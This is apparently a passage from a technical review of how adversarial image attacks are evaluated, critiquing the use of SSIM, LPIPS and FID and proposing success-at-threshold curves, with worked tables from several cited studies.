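| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 | Image 5 | Average over successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 0.98 | 0.95 | – | – | – | 0.965 |
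| Attack B | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.910 |

Attack B has a higher SSIM than attack A on both images where A succeeds, and B also succeeds on the other three. B's average SSIM is lower only because it includes those three harder images.

Including failures in the average doesn't necessarily help, because many minimum-norm attacks return the original image when they fail, and that image has an SSIM of 1. A's average would then rise to 0.986, and an attack that never succeeded would average 1. Authors could instead average over the images that both attacks break, where B leads by 0.975 to 0.965, although this leaves out the hard images.

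The choice hardly affects the comparison between DASH and CW with no added defence, since both attacks fool the model on nearly every image. It could matter for DI-FGSM, which succeeds on about 65% of images on the first CIFAR-100 model.

### LPIPS and FID as second opinions

LPIPS adds up the weighted differences between a network's responses to the two images, layer by layer:

LPIPS = Σₗ (1 / HₗWₗ) · Σ ‖wₗ ⊙ (y¹ₗ − y²ₗ)‖²

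Here y¹ₗ and y²ₗ are the responses to the two images at one position in layer l, wₗ contains learned weights, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. The inner sum covers all Hₗ × Wₗ positions in the layer.

LPIPS and SSIM can rank the same attack at opposite extremes. Nafi and colleagues compared five black-box attacks on two CIFAR-10 models, and on both models the Sign Flip attack had the best LPIPS but the worst SSIM and FID. Without ratings from people, we can't tell which measure better reflects how visible the attack is.

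FID compares only the means and covariances of two sets of image features, so it does not depend on which altered image came from which original. If an attack replaced every image with a different one from the same set, using each image once, FID would be zero.

FID is also unreliable on small sets of images. The usual network gives 2,048 responses per image, so the covariance matrix has about 2.1 million distinct entries to estimate. The responses to 1,000 images can vary in at most 999 independent directions out of 2,048. Two such sets of different, unaltered photos therefore have an FID well above zero.

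Using the same 1,000 originals as the reference set reduces the bias, because unaltered images then score exactly zero, but it doesn't remove it. Suppose an attack shifts each image's responses in a random direction, with total variance V and no shift on average. The part of FID that compares means should be zero, but its expected value with n images is V/n. That is ten times larger with 1,000 images than with 10,000, so FID scores from sets of different sizes aren't comparable.

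Fazlija and colleagues' results may show this effect. They used another network to calculate the same kind of distance between each attack's successful images and the unaltered photos. The image counts below follow from the success rates.

| Attack | Altered photos (about) | Average rating by people | Fréchet distance (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| NCF | 2,730 | −1.69 | 147 |
| DiffAttack | 1,340 | −1.39 | 696 |
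| ACA | 1,270 | −1.16 | 793 |
| cAdv | 910 | −1.67 | 548 |
| SemAdv | 420 | −1.06 | 1,329 |
| AdvPP | 240 | −0.52 | 1,865 |

The Fréchet distance ranks the six attacks in exactly the reverse of the order people gave. Fazlija and colleagues take this as a warning against automatic measures. However, the distance also rises as the number of photos per attack falls, with only cAdv out of order, so unequal set sizes could explain much of the reversal. Using the same 240 originals for every attack would be a fairer test, if that many had successful versions from all six.

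### Attacks trained on the score they report

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *A Perceptual Distortion Reduction Framework*, added an SSIM penalty to existing transfer attacks and tested them on 1,000 ImageNet images. Their results show how much such a penalty can raise SSIM without a similar gain in LPIPS. These figures are for MobileNet-v2, an undefended target:

| Attack | Success (%) | SSIM | LPIPS (lower is better) |
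|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM at 8/255 | 80.6 | 0.872 | 0.255 |
| MI-FGSM with SSIM penalty | 80.2 | 0.974 | 0.228 |
| DI-FGSM at 8/255 | 81.7 | 0.794 | 0.265 |
| DI-FGSM with SSIM penalty | 83.8 | 0.957 | 0.177 |

The penalty closed about 80% of the gap between SSIM and 1 for both attacks, but lowered LPIPS by only 10% and 33%. Lowering ε also raises SSIM, and it reduces LPIPS much more than the penalty does. Interpolating between Yang and colleagues' results at ε = 4/255 and 2/255 gives an estimated LPIPS of about 0.10 for ordinary MI-FGSM at an SSIM of 0.974. With the penalty, MI-FGSM has more than twice that LPIPS at the same SSIM. Two attacks with the same SSIM can therefore differ considerably in LPIPS if only one was trained on SSIM.

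DASH trains on SSIM too. Here is Nafi and colleagues' test with LPIPS in its loss again, this time with the LPIPS scores:

| Trained on | Average success (%) | SSIM (× 100) | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSIM | 99.77 | 94.43 | 0.0139 |
| LPIPS | 99.84 | 92.34 | 0.0155 |

Nafi and colleagues' conclusion that the choice of measure makes little difference holds for the success rate but not for SSIM. The LPIPS version of DASH scores 2.09 lower in SSIM, which is about 40 times DASH's lead over CW on this model, so it would rank second to CW instead of first.

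Training on LPIPS unexpectedly worsened the LPIPS score, possibly because the penalty was weaker. At these scores, 1 − SSIM is 0.056 and LPIPS is 0.014, so with the same λ the LPIPS term would have a quarter of the weight relative to the classifier's confidence. The LPIPS version would then allow larger changes, which is consistent with its slightly higher success rate.

The experiment therefore can't separate the advantage of training on SSIM from the effect of a stronger penalty. Nafi and colleagues could adjust λ until both versions had the same success rate, then compare them using human ratings or a measure that neither version trained on.

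### Success at a required SSIM

Separate averages for success and SSIM don't show whether the same images did well on both. A joint score does:

S(τ) = (images with a wrong label and SSIM ≥ τ) / (all counted images)

In the invented example with five images, both attacks score 40% at τ = 0.95. At τ = 0.85, attack A still scores 40%, but attack B scores 100%. Failures count against the attack, so breaking only easy images no longer helps it.

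Hameed and György plotted success rate against the minimum SSIM required for their SSIM-constrained attack and the elastic net attack, which limits ℓ1 and ℓ2 distances. The difference was largest on a CIFAR-10 model called Feature, where the SSIM attack broke every image with no minimum SSIM. It led the elastic net attack by about 10 points at a minimum of 0.8 and 20 points at 0.9. On MNIST, the curves crossed, and the elastic net attack did somewhat better than the basic SSIM attack at minimums above 0.8. Either attack could therefore have looked better if the comparison had used a single threshold.

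They also improved PGD with little extra compute by keeping the successful image with the highest SSIM from its 20 steps, instead of the last image. At a required SSIM of 0.8, this raised success by about 6 to 11 points. A comparison should apply the same rule to every iterative attack, or some of the difference between attacks will come from which step each one returns.

Yang and colleagues plot success against average SSIM instead, and argue that comparing success rates at the same ε alone is unfair. Their results contain a good example. At 8/255, DI-FGSM beats MI-FGSM on MobileNet-v2 by 81.7% to 80.6%, but its average SSIM is much lower, 0.794 against 0.872. Interpolating to an SSIM of 0.872 gives DI-FGSM a success rate of about 67%, so MI-FGSM leads by some 13 points. (MI-FGSM had three surrogate models and DI-FGSM only one, so this doesn't show that MI-FGSM is the better algorithm.)

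An attack can have a high average SSIM even if many of its images have a low one. If half of its images score 0.99 and half score 0.75, the average is 0.87, but only half would pass a minimum SSIM of 0.8. Applying the minimum to each image, as Hameed and György do, avoids this problem. It still favours attacks trained on SSIM, so a second curve with a limit on LPIPS would be a useful check for attacks that weren't trained on LPIPS.
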